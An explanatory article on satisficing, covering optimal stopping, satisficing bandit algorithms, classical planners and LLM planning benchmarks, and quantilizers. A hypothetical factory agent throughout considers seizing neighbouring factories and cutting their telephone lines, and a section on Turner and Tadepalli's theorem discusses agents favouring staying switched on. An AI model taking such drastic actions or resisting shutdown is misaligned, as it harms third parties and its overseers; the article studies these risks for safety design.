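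The threshold stays the same throughout the search because the seller's prospects are the same after every refusal. A deadline makes the threshold fall as the search goes on. Suppose looking is free, but the seller will receive only three offers and can't return to one already refused. The last offer is worth 0.5 on average, so the second is worth taking only if it is above 0.5. The last two together are therefore worth 0.625 on average, which is the threshold for the first. The seller can calculate all these thresholds before the search begins, whereas Simon's chooser lowers its aspiration level because acceptable options have proved scarce.

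When options differ in cost and prospects, the searcher also has to decide which to examine first. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979 for options with independent values, where the searcher may return to any option already examined. He gave each option i a reservation value zᵢ, defined by

cᵢ = E[max(Xᵢ − zᵢ, 0)]

where Xᵢ is the option's unknown value and cᵢ the cost of finding it out. The searcher examines options in descending order of reservation value, and stops when the best value found is at least as high as every remaining reservation value.

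Suppose the factory owner can test two new processes, giving up 2 widgets per test, and may adopt only a tested process. Process A will turn out to make 50 widgets with probability 0.2 and otherwise none. Process B will turn out to make either 28 or 12, with equal probability. For A, 0.2(50 − z) = 2 gives a reservation value of 40. For B, 0.5(28 − z) = 2 gives 24. The owner should test A first and stop if it works, even though A's mean output is 10 and B's is 20. This order yields 22.4 widgets on average after subtracting those given up for testing, while starting with B yields 22.0 at best. The difference arises because the owner avoids the 2-widget test of B the one time in five that A works.

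Weitzman's rule favours options with a small chance of being very good. Suppose studying a drastic plan uses up half a widget, and there is a 1% chance that the plan yields 999 widgets on average and a 99% chance that it yields none. Its reservation value is then 949, so an agent following the rule would study it before any ordinary plan. Deducting widgets for each plan a maximizer considers can therefore shorten its search without making its choice any less drastic.

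Defenders of satisficing can reply to the claim that their rule is just optimal stopping by arguing that working out the best threshold may not be worth the effort. For example, if the seller with c = 0.02 guesses a threshold of 0.7, he nets 0.783 on average, compared with 0.8 for the optimal threshold. The difference is less than the cost of one look, so it would not justify much calculation.

However, the seller can't know that 0.7 is a good guess without doing some of the arithmetic, and deciding how much to do is another decision that takes effort. Eventually he has to act on a rule he hasn't shown to be optimal. This reply is weaker when somebody can calculate a threshold once and use it thousands of times, as the designer of a machine might.

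The formula also requires the seller to know the range of offers. If the highest possible offer is really 0.75, a seller who insists on 0.8 searches forever and pays 0.02 each time. The right threshold would have been about 0.58. Simon's chooser, which lowers its level when nothing acceptable turns up, would eventually recover from this mistake.

### Options whose values must be learned by trial

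A seller can see how much each offer is worth. In a multi-armed bandit problem, such as choosing among slot machines, each trial reveals only one reward, which may be unusually high or low, so an option that looks acceptable after three trials may not be. The agent has to divide its trials between exploring, to learn more about the options, and exploiting what it has learned.

The 2015 paper by Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard defines two sets of four satisficing objectives for this problem. The first set uses an option's average reward. Each objective requires the agent to find either the option with the best average or any option whose average reaches a threshold, and to do so either with certainty or with a confidence of 1 − δ. The second set makes the same distinctions but replaces the average reward with the chance that a single reward is high enough.

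All eight reduce to standard bandit problems in which the agent maximizes something. For the second set, the agent can record a 1 when a reward is high enough and a 0 when it isn't. The average of these records estimates the chance of success, so the agent again compares averages. If rewards are normally distributed, the conversion used earlier for the production line lets an algorithm for one set work for the other.

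The larger difference in behaviour, noted earlier, is that an agent content with 95% confidence can eventually stop exploring. Reverdy and colleagues originally published a proof that the bound on how often such an agent tries poor options does not grow with time. That proof contained a mistake, and *Correction to "Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems"* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2021) replaced the bounds. The new bounds grow as follows, where N is the number of trials.

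| What the agent wants | Confidence required | Growth of the upper bound on trials of a poor option |
|---|---|---|
| Best average | Certainty | log N |
| Average above a threshold | Certainty | log N |
| Best average | 1 − δ | log log N |
| Average above a threshold | 1 − δ | log log N |

The correction makes little practical difference because log log N grows very slowly. With one choice of the constants and δ at 0.1, going from a thousand trials to a million raises the bound for a threshold by only about 11%, while log N doubles. A growing upper bound also doesn't prove that the agent keeps exploring, since the true number of trials may be lower.

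### How much a learning satisficer has to lose

A more serious dispute concerns the second row of the table. Reverdy and colleagues claimed that an agent requiring certainty must keep losing reward at a logarithmic rate. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) show in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* that this is wrong. The claim relied on a theorem about agents that must find all of the m best options, but a satisficer needs to find only one acceptable option. The 2021 correction did not address this error.

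Michel and colleagues measure loss by satisficing regret, the sum of the shortfalls below the threshold over all trials. Their simplest algorithm tries every option once and then follows the standard rule for learning satisficers described earlier, which takes the option with the highest observed average if that average reaches the threshold and otherwise chooses at random.

Suppose at least one option's true average is above the threshold. Let dᵢ be the amount by which an unacceptable option i falls short, and g the amount by which the best option exceeds the threshold. If the noise in each reward is no worse than that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, total satisficing regret is never more than

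the sum, over unacceptable options, of dᵢ + 2/dᵢ + 2dᵢ/g²

however long the agent continues. For instance, if one machine averages 8 widgets a day, another averages 12 and the threshold is 10, the agent can expect to lose no more than 4 widgets in total. If the better machine averages only 10.5, the limit is 19, because the agent will more often mistake it for an unacceptable one.

The three terms correspond to three ways of choosing a bad option. The first trial of the option accounts for dᵢ. After that, the agent may choose the option because its observed average is too high by chance. The probability of this after n trials is at most exp(−ndᵢ²/2), and these probabilities sum to at most 2/dᵢ² over all n. The agent may also choose the option at random because every observed average is below the threshold. In that case, the agent is equally likely to choose the best option, which would add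 evidence about that option. The best option's observed average is misleadingly low at most 2/g² times in expectation.

However, the agent must keep monitoring the averages. If it explored for a while and then committed to one machine forever, with a 1% chance of having picked the machine that averages 8, it would lose an expected 0.02 widgets every day. An ordinary maximizing algorithm also keeps losing widgets. UCB1, a standard one, adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's observed average and picks the option with the highest total. An option's margin grows slowly while the agent isn't choosing it, so the agent keeps retrying bad options.

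If no option reaches the threshold, satisficing regret grows with every trial whatever the agent does, so Michel and colleagues instead measure ordinary regret, the loss relative to the best option. Their second algorithm, Sat-UCB, exploits any option whose observed average is at or above the threshold. If there is none, it picks at random among options whose average could reach the threshold given the margin for uncertainty. If there are none of those either, it follows UCB1. Satisficing regret therefore stays bounded when the threshold is below the best average, and ordinary regret grows only logarithmically when it isn't.

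In simulations with 20 options, four of them acceptable, Sat-UCB soon settled on an acceptable option while UCB1 kept exploring. A simplified version did even better, although Michel and colleagues could not prove that its satisficing regret stays bounded.

These bounds concern expected losses, and an algorithm with a small expected loss may still occasionally incur a very large one. For UCB1 and similar algorithms, the probability that regret grows in proportion to N falls no faster than 1/N. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) proves that a satisficing algorithm can combine constant expected satisficing regret with a light-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are far less likely.

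Because the agent is instructed to try every option once, it seizes the neighbouring factories within four days if the options are the four plans. Seizing them almost certainly yields 1,000 widgets, the highest observed average, so the agent keeps choosing that plan.

The designer could remove the opening round without changing the bound the proof gives. Suppose the agent starts with a normal batch and tries other plans only when no plan it has tried averages at least 10. There is a 40% chance that one of the first ten batches fails, and a single failure that early pulls the observed average below 10. The agent then picks a plan at random, with a one-in-four chance of picking the seizure each time. An agent that knew the true averages would have no reason to explore, since the normal batch is acceptable. Lower thresholds reduce this risk because an ordinary plan's average can then stay high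 enough despite a failure.

### When the aspiration is out of reach

Other learning rules include exploration in the way they value each option. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* analyses one called risk-sensitive satisficing, for rewards of 1 or 0. If the agent has tried option i nᵢ times with an observed average of rᵢ, and t is the aspiration level, the option's value is

nᵢ(rᵢ − t)

and the agent always picks the option with the highest value. When every average is below t, this favours options with few trials. With t at 0.7, an option that has averaged 0.4 over seven trials has a value of −2.1, and one that has averaged 0.6 over two trials has a value of −0.2, so the agent picks the second. When both averages are above t, the rule favours options with many trials. With t at 0.3, the same two options have values of 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent picks the first, which has the lower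 average but the longer record.

If some option's true average is above t, the agent eventually settles on such options. If t is midway between the best and second-best averages, only the best option is acceptable, and the total loss relative to always choosing it stays finite. The proof that the loss stays finite uses approximations, which the paper supports with simulations. To set t at the midpoint, a designer would already need to know a good deal about the options.

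*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) examines what the rule does when no option can reach t. Each trial then lowers the chosen option's value by t − mᵢ on average, where mᵢ is the option's true average reward. The agent always chooses the option with the highest current value, which keeps the values close together. In the long run nᵢ(t − mᵢ) is about equal for all the options, so each option's share of the trials is proportional to 1/(t − mᵢ).

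Suppose two machines succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. If t is 0.7, the agent settles on the better machine. If t is 1, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, so the worse machine gets a third of the trials forever. If t is 0.81, it gets only about 4.5% of them. The further the aspiration is above what the machines can achieve, the more evenly the agent spreads its trials, so an agent with an extremely high aspiration chooses good and bad options almost equally often.

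Shinriki and colleagues also show that the rule ranks options as if it estimated each one's reward by

(1 − ρᵢ)t + ρᵢrᵢ

where ρᵢ is the option's share of all trials so far. An option the agent has abandoned therefore looks more and more like t as the agent spends its trials elsewhere, although the data on that option have not changed. With t at 0.6, an option that averaged 0.2 over 50 of the first 100 trials has an estimate of 0.4. After 400 more trials of other options, its estimate is 0.56. Whether animals revalue abandoned options in this way is still an untested prediction.

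In 1,000 simulations with eight options and t set to 1, the loss relative to the best option grew linearly when the aspiration level was fixed. The researchers then let the agent lower the level using its data. The adjusted level can stay high while the agent knows little about the alternatives, and it moves towards the best observed average as evidence against them accumulates. This reduced the loss below that of the simplified Sat-UCB.

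They have no proof that the adjustment works in general, and not every satisficer with an impossible goal fails to settle as this rule does. Sat-UCB also keeps exploring when the threshold is too high, but it is designed to fall back on a maximizing algorithm. Its trials of inferior options therefore grow only logarithmically and make up a shrinking share of the total.

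## Satisficing and optimal planning in classical AI

Learning satisficers have to find out how good their options are, but in 1975 Herbert Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane studied a search in which the odds are known and every success is equally good. For example, suppose a treasure hunter can dig at several sites, where site i holds a treasure with probability pᵢ and costs cᵢ to dig. One treasure is enough, and she only has to decide the order in which to dig.

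Suppose site A has a 0.6 chance of holding a treasure and costs 6 to dig, while site B has a 0.3 chance and costs 1, and the two are independent. She digs the second site only if the first is empty, so the expected costs are

B first: 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.2

A first: 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

She should start with B, although A is twice as likely to succeed. Starting with A has an expected cost of c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B, and starting with B has an expected cost of c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. The second is lower exactly when p_B/c_B is greater than p_A/c_A. With more sites, the same comparison applies to any two neighbours in the order, so the best order runs from the highest ratio of probability to cost to the lowest. Weitzman's stopping rule gives the same order when all prizes are equal.

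The rule needs correcting when one layer must be dug before another. Suppose a third site, C, has a top layer with a 0.05 chance of treasure and a lower layer with a 0.8 chance, and each layer costs 1 to dig. The top layer's ratio is only 0.05, the lowest of any layer the hunter could dig first, but the two layers together have a 0.81 chance of treasure at an expected cost of 1.95, a ratio of about 0.42. The hunter should therefore dig C before B.

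Either order for A and B finds a treasure with probability 0.72, so this satisficer loses nothing by her own standard. She optimizes her search and doesn't care which treasure she gets. A planning program also has to consider the effort of carrying out the plan it finds, in addition to the effort of searching for it.

### Planning problems and four standards for a plan

In classical planning, the planner knows the current state of the world and every action has a certain result. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, describe a state by giving a value to each of a finite number of variables, such as the location of a truck. A planning problem then consists of:

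- an initial state
- a set of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before the planner can use it, effects on the variables, and a cost of zero or more
- a goal, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest free

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is executed. The plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

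Let C* be the cost of the cheapest plan. An optimal planner must return a plan that costs C*, while a satisficing planner may return any valid plan. Between these are bounded-suboptimal planners, which must return a plan that costs at most wC* for a chosen w ≥ 1, and bounded-cost planners, which must return a plan within a fixed budget. These two requirements are the earlier fraction-of-best and fixed-level thresholds, applied to costs.

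Suppose the factory has made its 10 widgets and a truck has to take them to the customer. There are three routes, each through a different junction. The planner is given the amount of fuel each stretch of road uses. It estimates the fuel still needed from a junction as the amount the truck would use on a straight road from there to the customer.

| Route | Fuel to the junction | Fuel from there to the customer | Total | Estimate at the junction |
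|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Bridge | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Track across the neighbours' land | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

A planner facing billions of possible states can't examine them all, so it has to choose which ones to explore.

### How the search decides where to look

A planner can keep a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes one off the list, tries every action available there and adds the resulting states. Let g(n) be the cost of the cheapest known way to reach state n, and let the heuristic h(n) be the estimated cost of getting from n to the goal. The heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, as with the straight-line estimates above.

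Greedy best-first search explores the state with the lowest h, the estimated cost of reaching the goal from that state. A*, a standard method for finding optimal plans, explores the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and the sum estimates the total cost of a plan through it. Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, uses g + wh. A higher weight w makes the search favour states that look close to the goal and reduces the influence of the cost of reaching them.

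| Method | Coast road | Bridge | Neighbours' land | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (h) | 1 | 3 | 6 | Coast road, cost 12 |
| Weighted A* with w = 2 (g + 2h) | 11 | 10 | 14 | Bridge, cost 9 |
| A* (g + h) | 10 | 7 | 8 | Neighbours' land, cost 8 |

Greedy search goes to the coast junction, finds the customer one step further and stops. A* explores the bridge first and finds that it leads to the customer for 9. It keeps searching because the junction at the neighbours' land has a score of 8 and might lead to a cheaper plan. It explores that junction, finds the customer for 8 and returns that plan, since no state left on the list has a lower score. Weighted A* also explores the bridge first, but it accepts the plan for 9 and stops, because 9 is below the scores of both remaining junctions.

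Weighted A* never returns a plan that costs more than wC*, provided that h is admissible and the search reconsiders a state whenever it finds a cheaper way there. To see why, follow a cheapest plan from the initial state until it comes to the first state, n, that the search has not yet explored at its lowest possible cost. The search has explored the state before n at its lowest cost, so n is on the list with the right value of g. Let h*(n) be the true remaining cost from n. Since h(n) ≤ h*(n) and w ≥ 1,

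g(n) + wh(n) ≤ g(n) + wh*(n) ≤ w[g(n) + h*(n)] = wC*

The last step holds because n is on a lowest-cost plan. A goal state's estimate is 0, so when the search takes one off the list, its score is the cost of the plan. The search always takes the state with the lowest score, so this cost is at most n's score, which is at most wC*. Setting w to 1 shows that A* is optimal.

The bound is a worst case. With w = 2, it allowed a plan costing up to 16, but the search found one costing 9. A fraction-of-best threshold requires a bound on how good the best option can be, and the admissible heuristic provides one, because no unexplored plan can cost less than its g + h.

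A bounded-cost search can use its budget to choose which state to explore next. Potential search, which Roni Stern, Rami Puzis and Ariel Felner introduced in 2011, explores the state with the lowest h/(C − g), where C is the budget, h is the estimated remaining cost and C − g is the remaining budget. With a budget of 10 for the delivery, the ratios are 1 for the coast road, 0.5 for the bridge and 0.75 for the neighbours' land, so the search takes the bridge. With a budget of 12, the coast road has the lowest ratio and the search returns that plan. With a budget of 8, only the neighbours' land is left, and with a budget of 7 the search reports that no plan exists within the budget.

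The optimal planner always sends the truck across the neighbours' land, because the goal concerns only the customer and the costs include only fuel. In this example, greedy search avoids the land because of its straight-line estimate, not because of its lower standard. If the estimate at that junction had been 0.5, greedy search would have gone there first.

### When settling for any plan is easier

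In the worst case, accepting any plan may not make planning much easier. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, compare two yes-or-no questions: whether a problem has any plan, and whether it has a plan within a given budget. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that both are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no known method solves them all in polynomial time.

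With v true-or-false variables, there are 2ᵛ states. A plan never needs to visit a state twice, so if any plan exists, one exists with at most 2ᵛ − 1 actions. Deciding whether any plan exists is therefore the same as deciding whether one exists within a budget of (2ᵛ − 1) times the highest action cost. A budget also adds little to the memory a planner needs. A program that guesses a plan one action at a time needs to store only the current state and the remaining budget, and by Savitch's theorem, a systematic search can replace the guessing and still use only polynomial memory.

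These results cover every problem that the planning language can express. In narrower classes, accepting any valid plan can take much less computation than finding the shortest one. In one of Bylander's classes, actions have no preconditions and each makes up to three things true. Suppose the factory needs twenty kinds of part, and each supplier delivers up to three kinds. To find out whether it can get them all, the agent only has to check that each kind has a supplier, because ordering from every supplier is then a valid plan. Finding out whether a given number of orders is enough is NP-complete, because one delivery can meet several needs and the agent has to work out which deliveries combine best. If each supplier delivers at most two kinds, the smallest number of orders is also easy to find.

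The same contrast appears in the blocks world, a standard AI test problem in which a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks on a table, moving one uncovered block at a time. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that the planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, and the plan can be written out in time proportional to the size of the problem, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

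A slightly more careful method guarantees a plan no more than twice as long as the shortest. It moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can, and otherwise puts a misplaced block on the table. No block moves more than twice, blocks already in place don't move, and any plan has to move every misplaced block at least once. Finding the shortest plan is hard because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks, in which blocks are in each other's way. Putting one block on the table can resolve several deadlocks at once, so the choice of block affects the length of the plan.

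Here an agent can find a plan, even one within twice the optimum, with little computation, and needs a lot only for the final improvement to an optimal plan. This is close to Simon's original argument for satisficing.

### Satisficing planners that keep improving

Richter and Westphal's planner, LAMA, won the satisficing track of the International Planning Competition in 2008. It starts with greedy best-first search to find some plan quickly. The search switches between two lists of states, one for each of two heuristics. One heuristic estimates the remaining cost from a simplified version of the problem. The other counts the landmarks that the plan has yet to achieve. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan. In the delivery problem, for example, the widgets have to be on the truck at some point, whichever route it takes.

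Once LAMA has a plan, it looks for a lower-cost one. It runs weighted A* repeatedly with decreasing weights, restarting from the initial state whenever it finds an improvement, until it has searched everything or is stopped. On the delivery problem, using the estimates above and weights of 2 and then 1, this method would return the coast road, then the bridge and finally the route over the neighbours' land. The longer it runs, the more it behaves like an optimal planner, which here means using the neighbours' land. LAMA's own heuristics are not admissible, so its weights don't guarantee how close a plan is to the optimum.

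Considering cost too early can prevent a planner from finding any plan. In one of the 2008 problems, every action is free except opening a new stack, so an estimate based only on cost barely distinguishes one state from another. Richter and Westphal found that in some domains a search that ignored costs solved far more problems, although the later rounds of weighted A* greatly improved the plans.

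The competition's scoring encourages this continued search. The competition has had separate tracks for optimal and satisficing planners since 2004, and an agile track, which ignores plan quality and rewards speed, since 2014. Coles, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition*, also describe a cost-bounded track, in which planners look for a plan with a cost below a given bound. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, report the classical results for 2023. In the table, C is the cost of the planner's lowest-cost plan, C* is the cost of a reference plan, which was optimal for most tasks, and T is the time in seconds to find a solution.

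| Track | Score for a solved task | Time limit | Winner and total score | LAMA's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 30 minutes | Ragnarok, 77 | Not applicable |
| Satisficing | C*/C | 30 minutes | Scorpion Maidu, 71.9, and Levitron, 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Agile | 1 if T < 1, otherwise 1 − log T/log 300 | 5 minutes | DecStar, 40.3 | 40.3 |

If the delivery were a task in the satisficing track, the coast road would score 8/12, or 0.67, the bridge 0.89 and the neighbours' land 1. A planner is scored only on the best plan it finds and gets no credit for finishing early, so one that stopped at its first plan could lose points. Planners in this track are called "satisficing" because they don't have to prove their plans optimal, but they score higher the closer their plans are to optimal.

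The agile track comes closer to rewarding the first acceptable option found. A planner that finds the coast road in one second scores 1, while one that takes ten seconds to find the route that uses the least fuel scores 0.60. But the planner still has a score to maximize, which depends on time instead of fuel.

LAMA was a baseline in the 2023 International Planning Competition, so it wasn't eligible to win, but only three entrants scored higher in the satisficing track and none did in the agile track. The 2023 numeric track, which adds quantities such as fuel levels, also used a greedy search as the baseline for satisficing planners, and no entrant beat it. The competition ran numeric tracks again in 2026, with the same division into optimal, satisficing and agile.

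LAMA's result raised the question of whether planners had improved since 2008. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rerunning 29 planners from the competition's history on modern computers, using problems from 42 domains. It measured coverage, the number of problems for which a planner finds any valid plan within the time and memory limits. The best planner from 2000 solved 537 problems, the 2011 version of LAMA solved 781, and Levitron solved 953, 22% more than LAMA. Planners have therefore continued to improve, although some old ones still do best in particular domains. For example, System R, from 2000, solves all 30 problems in one domain where almost no other planner solves more than 20.

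### Language models as planners

Coverage matches the strict definition of satisficing planning because it counts a long plan as much as a short one. It is also the main measure in recent tests of large language models. In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward, the classical planner that LAMA is based on, and concluded that even the best model didn't plan robustly.

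Later models did much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models without tools on 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains. A separate program checked every plan and rejected invalid ones. The classical planners the paper compared them with had 30 minutes per problem. The paper also tested the language models after replacing all the names in the problems with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

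| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Random names don't fully rule out recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows it often recognized four of the domains, including a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems than before, so recall can't explain most of its success.

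Results also vary widely between domains. With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 in another where LAMA solved 34. The models also need far more computing power. A classical planner typically solves a problem in seconds on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. A complete search that finishes without finding a plan also proves that none exists, which a language model's failure to find one does not.

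These numbers don't measure how good the plans are. In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch, the easy method that Gupta and Nau describe. When only the top block of a tall tower is out of place, this method takes the whole tower apart, even though a single move might be enough. Such a plan counts as much as any other toward coverage, but it would score poorly in the competition's satisficing track. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan.

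Other researchers have language models write programs that do the planning. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), Dillon Chen and colleagues had models write policies, programs that choose the next action in any state of a given domain. The policies solved 563 problems, while LAMA solved 557. The models also wrote heuristics for a search that is guaranteed to find a plan eventually if one exists. This search performed more evenly across domains but solved fewer problems in total.

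Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had already used language models to write heuristics for greedy best-first search in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025). The search solved more problems with these heuristics, written in Python, than with the standard heuristic that LAMA adapts, even when the standard heuristic ran in much faster C++. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar approach to numeric problems, with heuristics written in Rust that match the best numeric planners in many cases. In these systems the language model's heuristic only guides the search, which applies the actions and checks the goal itself. A bad heuristic can make the search slow or its plans far from optimal, but it can't make the search accept an invalid plan.

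## Choosing at random or by a second criterion among acceptable options

A satisficing planner returns the first valid plan its search finds. An agent that can see all its acceptable options needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule can affect the neighbours more than the threshold does. With a threshold of 10 on expected utility, the factory agent accepts the normal batch, the gamble and the seizure. It then acts very differently under four selection rules.

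| Selection rule | Normal batch | Gamble | Seizure | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 340 |
| Chances in proportion to the reference distribution | 0.857 | 0.141 | 0.0014 | 12.1 |
| Least harm to others | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.45 |
| Highest chance of at least 10 widgets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 999 |

The table assumes that the agent measures harm correctly.

### Equal chances of what?

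When the agent chooses among acceptable options with equal probability, the outcome depends on how someone has divided its conduct into options, as it does with a rank threshold. If the agent lists two starting times for the seizure as separate plans, its chance of seizing the neighbouring factories rises from a third to a half. With a hundred starting times, it rises to 98%. Listing a hundred versions of the normal batch would make the seizure unlikely instead. None of these changes affects what the agent can do or how much it values the results.

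Counting becomes harder still when a plan has a continuous setting. Suppose a machine can run at any speed from one to three widgets an hour, which means each widget takes between 20 and 60 minutes. If the agent picks the speed uniformly at random, the machine has a one-half probability of running faster than two widgets an hour. If the agent picks the time per widget uniformly instead, that probability is only one quarter.

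Sampling in proportion to a reference distribution avoids both problems. Two versions of the seizure split the human manager's 0.001 probability of seizing, and the manager's habits determine how often each speed is chosen.

### Maximizing something else inside the acceptable set

A second criterion removes the need for chance. The agent chooses the acceptable plan x with the highest value of some function v(x), such as low harm, low effort or reliability. This is ordinary maximization with a constraint. If the values of v differ by less than K, the agent is maximizing

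v(x) + K·1_S(x)

where 1_S is the indicator function of the acceptable set. The bonus K is large enough that any acceptable plan beats any unacceptable one, and v settles the rest.

The threshold therefore stops the agent from trying to make more widgets, but the agent now optimizes v as hard as it can. Suppose the owner asks for the acceptable plan that brings the fewest complaints from the neighbours. A normal batch brings an occasional noise complaint. A seizure that also cuts the neighbours' telephone lines brings none, so the agent prefers it.

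A designer could also set a threshold on complaints and accept any plan that brings fewer than one a week. This makes the acceptable set smaller, but the agent still has to choose from it. Eventually it has to take the first acceptable plan it finds, draw one at random, or maximize something.

### What retargetability implies for a random satisficer

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general result that covers satisficers that choose among acceptable options with equal probability. In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, the player can either die to a nearby ghost at once or escape and finish with a cherry or an apple. A maximizer escapes under four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

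A satisficer that picks uniformly among the outcomes worth at least 3 always escapes under the two assignments that make death worth 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits are acceptable, so it is equally likely to die or escape, and no assignment makes it favour death. If the threshold is 7, only the best outcome is acceptable and the satisficer behaves like the maximizer, favouring escape under four assignments and death under two.

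The theorem generalizes this count. Let A and B be sets of outcomes, such as death and the two fruits. Suppose that for every assignment of utilities under which the agent favours A, there are n rearrangements of the same utilities under which it favours B, and that all the resulting assignments are different, including those that come from different starting assignments. Then the rearrangements that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli call such an agent retargetable from A to B. They show that a satisficer that chooses among acceptable options with equal probability meets the condition whenever B contains n copies of A, each obtained from A by swapping outcomes in a way that leaves the full list of options unchanged.

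They connect this to power because an agent usually has to survive or gain resources before it can reach the larger set of outcomes. An agent that has been switched off can reach only one outcome. If staying on keeps ten comparable outcomes within reach, at least ten times as many assignments favour staying on as favour being off.

However, an agent can have this tendency without pursuing anything. The same proposition covers an agent that minimizes its utility, and an agent that ignores utility and picks at random also tends to end up in the larger set. The result shows that a threshold doesn't remove the tendency in random satisficers, but it doesn't show that they strive for power.

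The assumptions also exclude a good deal:

- The theorem counts rearrangements of utilities, and designers don't choose among those at random. In the factory, some rearrangements would make 9 widgets worth more than 1,000.
- A copy must have the same probabilities as the original. None of the four factory plans is a copy of another, so the theorem does not apply to the choice between them.
- The agent's choice must respond to utilities in the right way. If the satisficer with a threshold of 3 always considers death first and stops at the first acceptable outcome, it dies under four of the six assignments.

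Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents. Their example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room. Changing the rewards couldn't retarget DQN to the other rooms, but it could send an algorithm that explored the whole level well almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states, which are closer to the real world.

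### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced it, describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. The designer supplies a reference distribution P and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and works down from the best, adding up reference probability until it reaches q. It then samples from that top fraction in proportion to P. The probability that it chooses plan x is

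- P(x)/q if x ranks above the cutoff
- whatever probability remains if x is the plan at the cutoff
- 0 if x ranks below the cutoff

With q = 0.5, the factory agent seizes the neighbouring factories with probability 0.001/0.5 = 0.2% and gambles with probability 0.099/0.5 = 19.8%. The normal batch is at the cutoff and gets the remaining 80%. The mean output is

0.002 × 999 + 0.198 × 12 + 0.8 × 10.45 = 12.73

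which is slightly more than the 11.16 that the human manager averages.

The agent from the table at the start of the section, which samples from the reference distribution until a plan averages at least 10 widgets, makes the same choices as a quantilizer with q = 0.7, because its three acceptable plans have a total reference probability of 0.7. Threshold agents and quantilizers respond differently when conditions change. Suppose a parts shortage cuts the yield of a successful normal batch to 9 widgets, so that the normal-batch plan averages 8.55. The threshold agent now accepts only the gamble and the seizure, and seizes the factories 1% of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 still seizes them 0.2% of the time, and it runs a small batch on 60% of days, although that plan averages only 9 widgets.

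A fixed threshold guarantees the quality of the accepted plan but lets its rarity vary. A quantilizer instead fixes the rarity and lets the quality vary, so it always has something acceptable to do, and the chance of the seizure can't rise as ordinary plans get worse.

### The bound on expected cost

Suppose each plan x has some expected cost c(x) that the utility function leaves out, such as harm to the neighbours. The cost can take any value from zero upwards, and the designer needn't know what it is. Write Q(x) for the quantilizer's probabilities. No plan gets more than P(x)/q, because plans above the cutoff get exactly that and the others get at most that. So

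E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ P(x)c(x)/q = E_P[c]/q

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. If a seizure does £1,000,000 of damage and the other plans do none, the human manager causes an average of £1,000 of damage a day, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 causes £2,000, and a maximizer causes £1,000,000.

MIRI also reports Taylor's result that no agent meeting this limit on costs has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. The limit has to hold for every possible cost function, including one that assigns a cost only to a single plan x, so it requires Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for each plan. To get the most expected utility under these caps, an agent should give the best plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does by definition.

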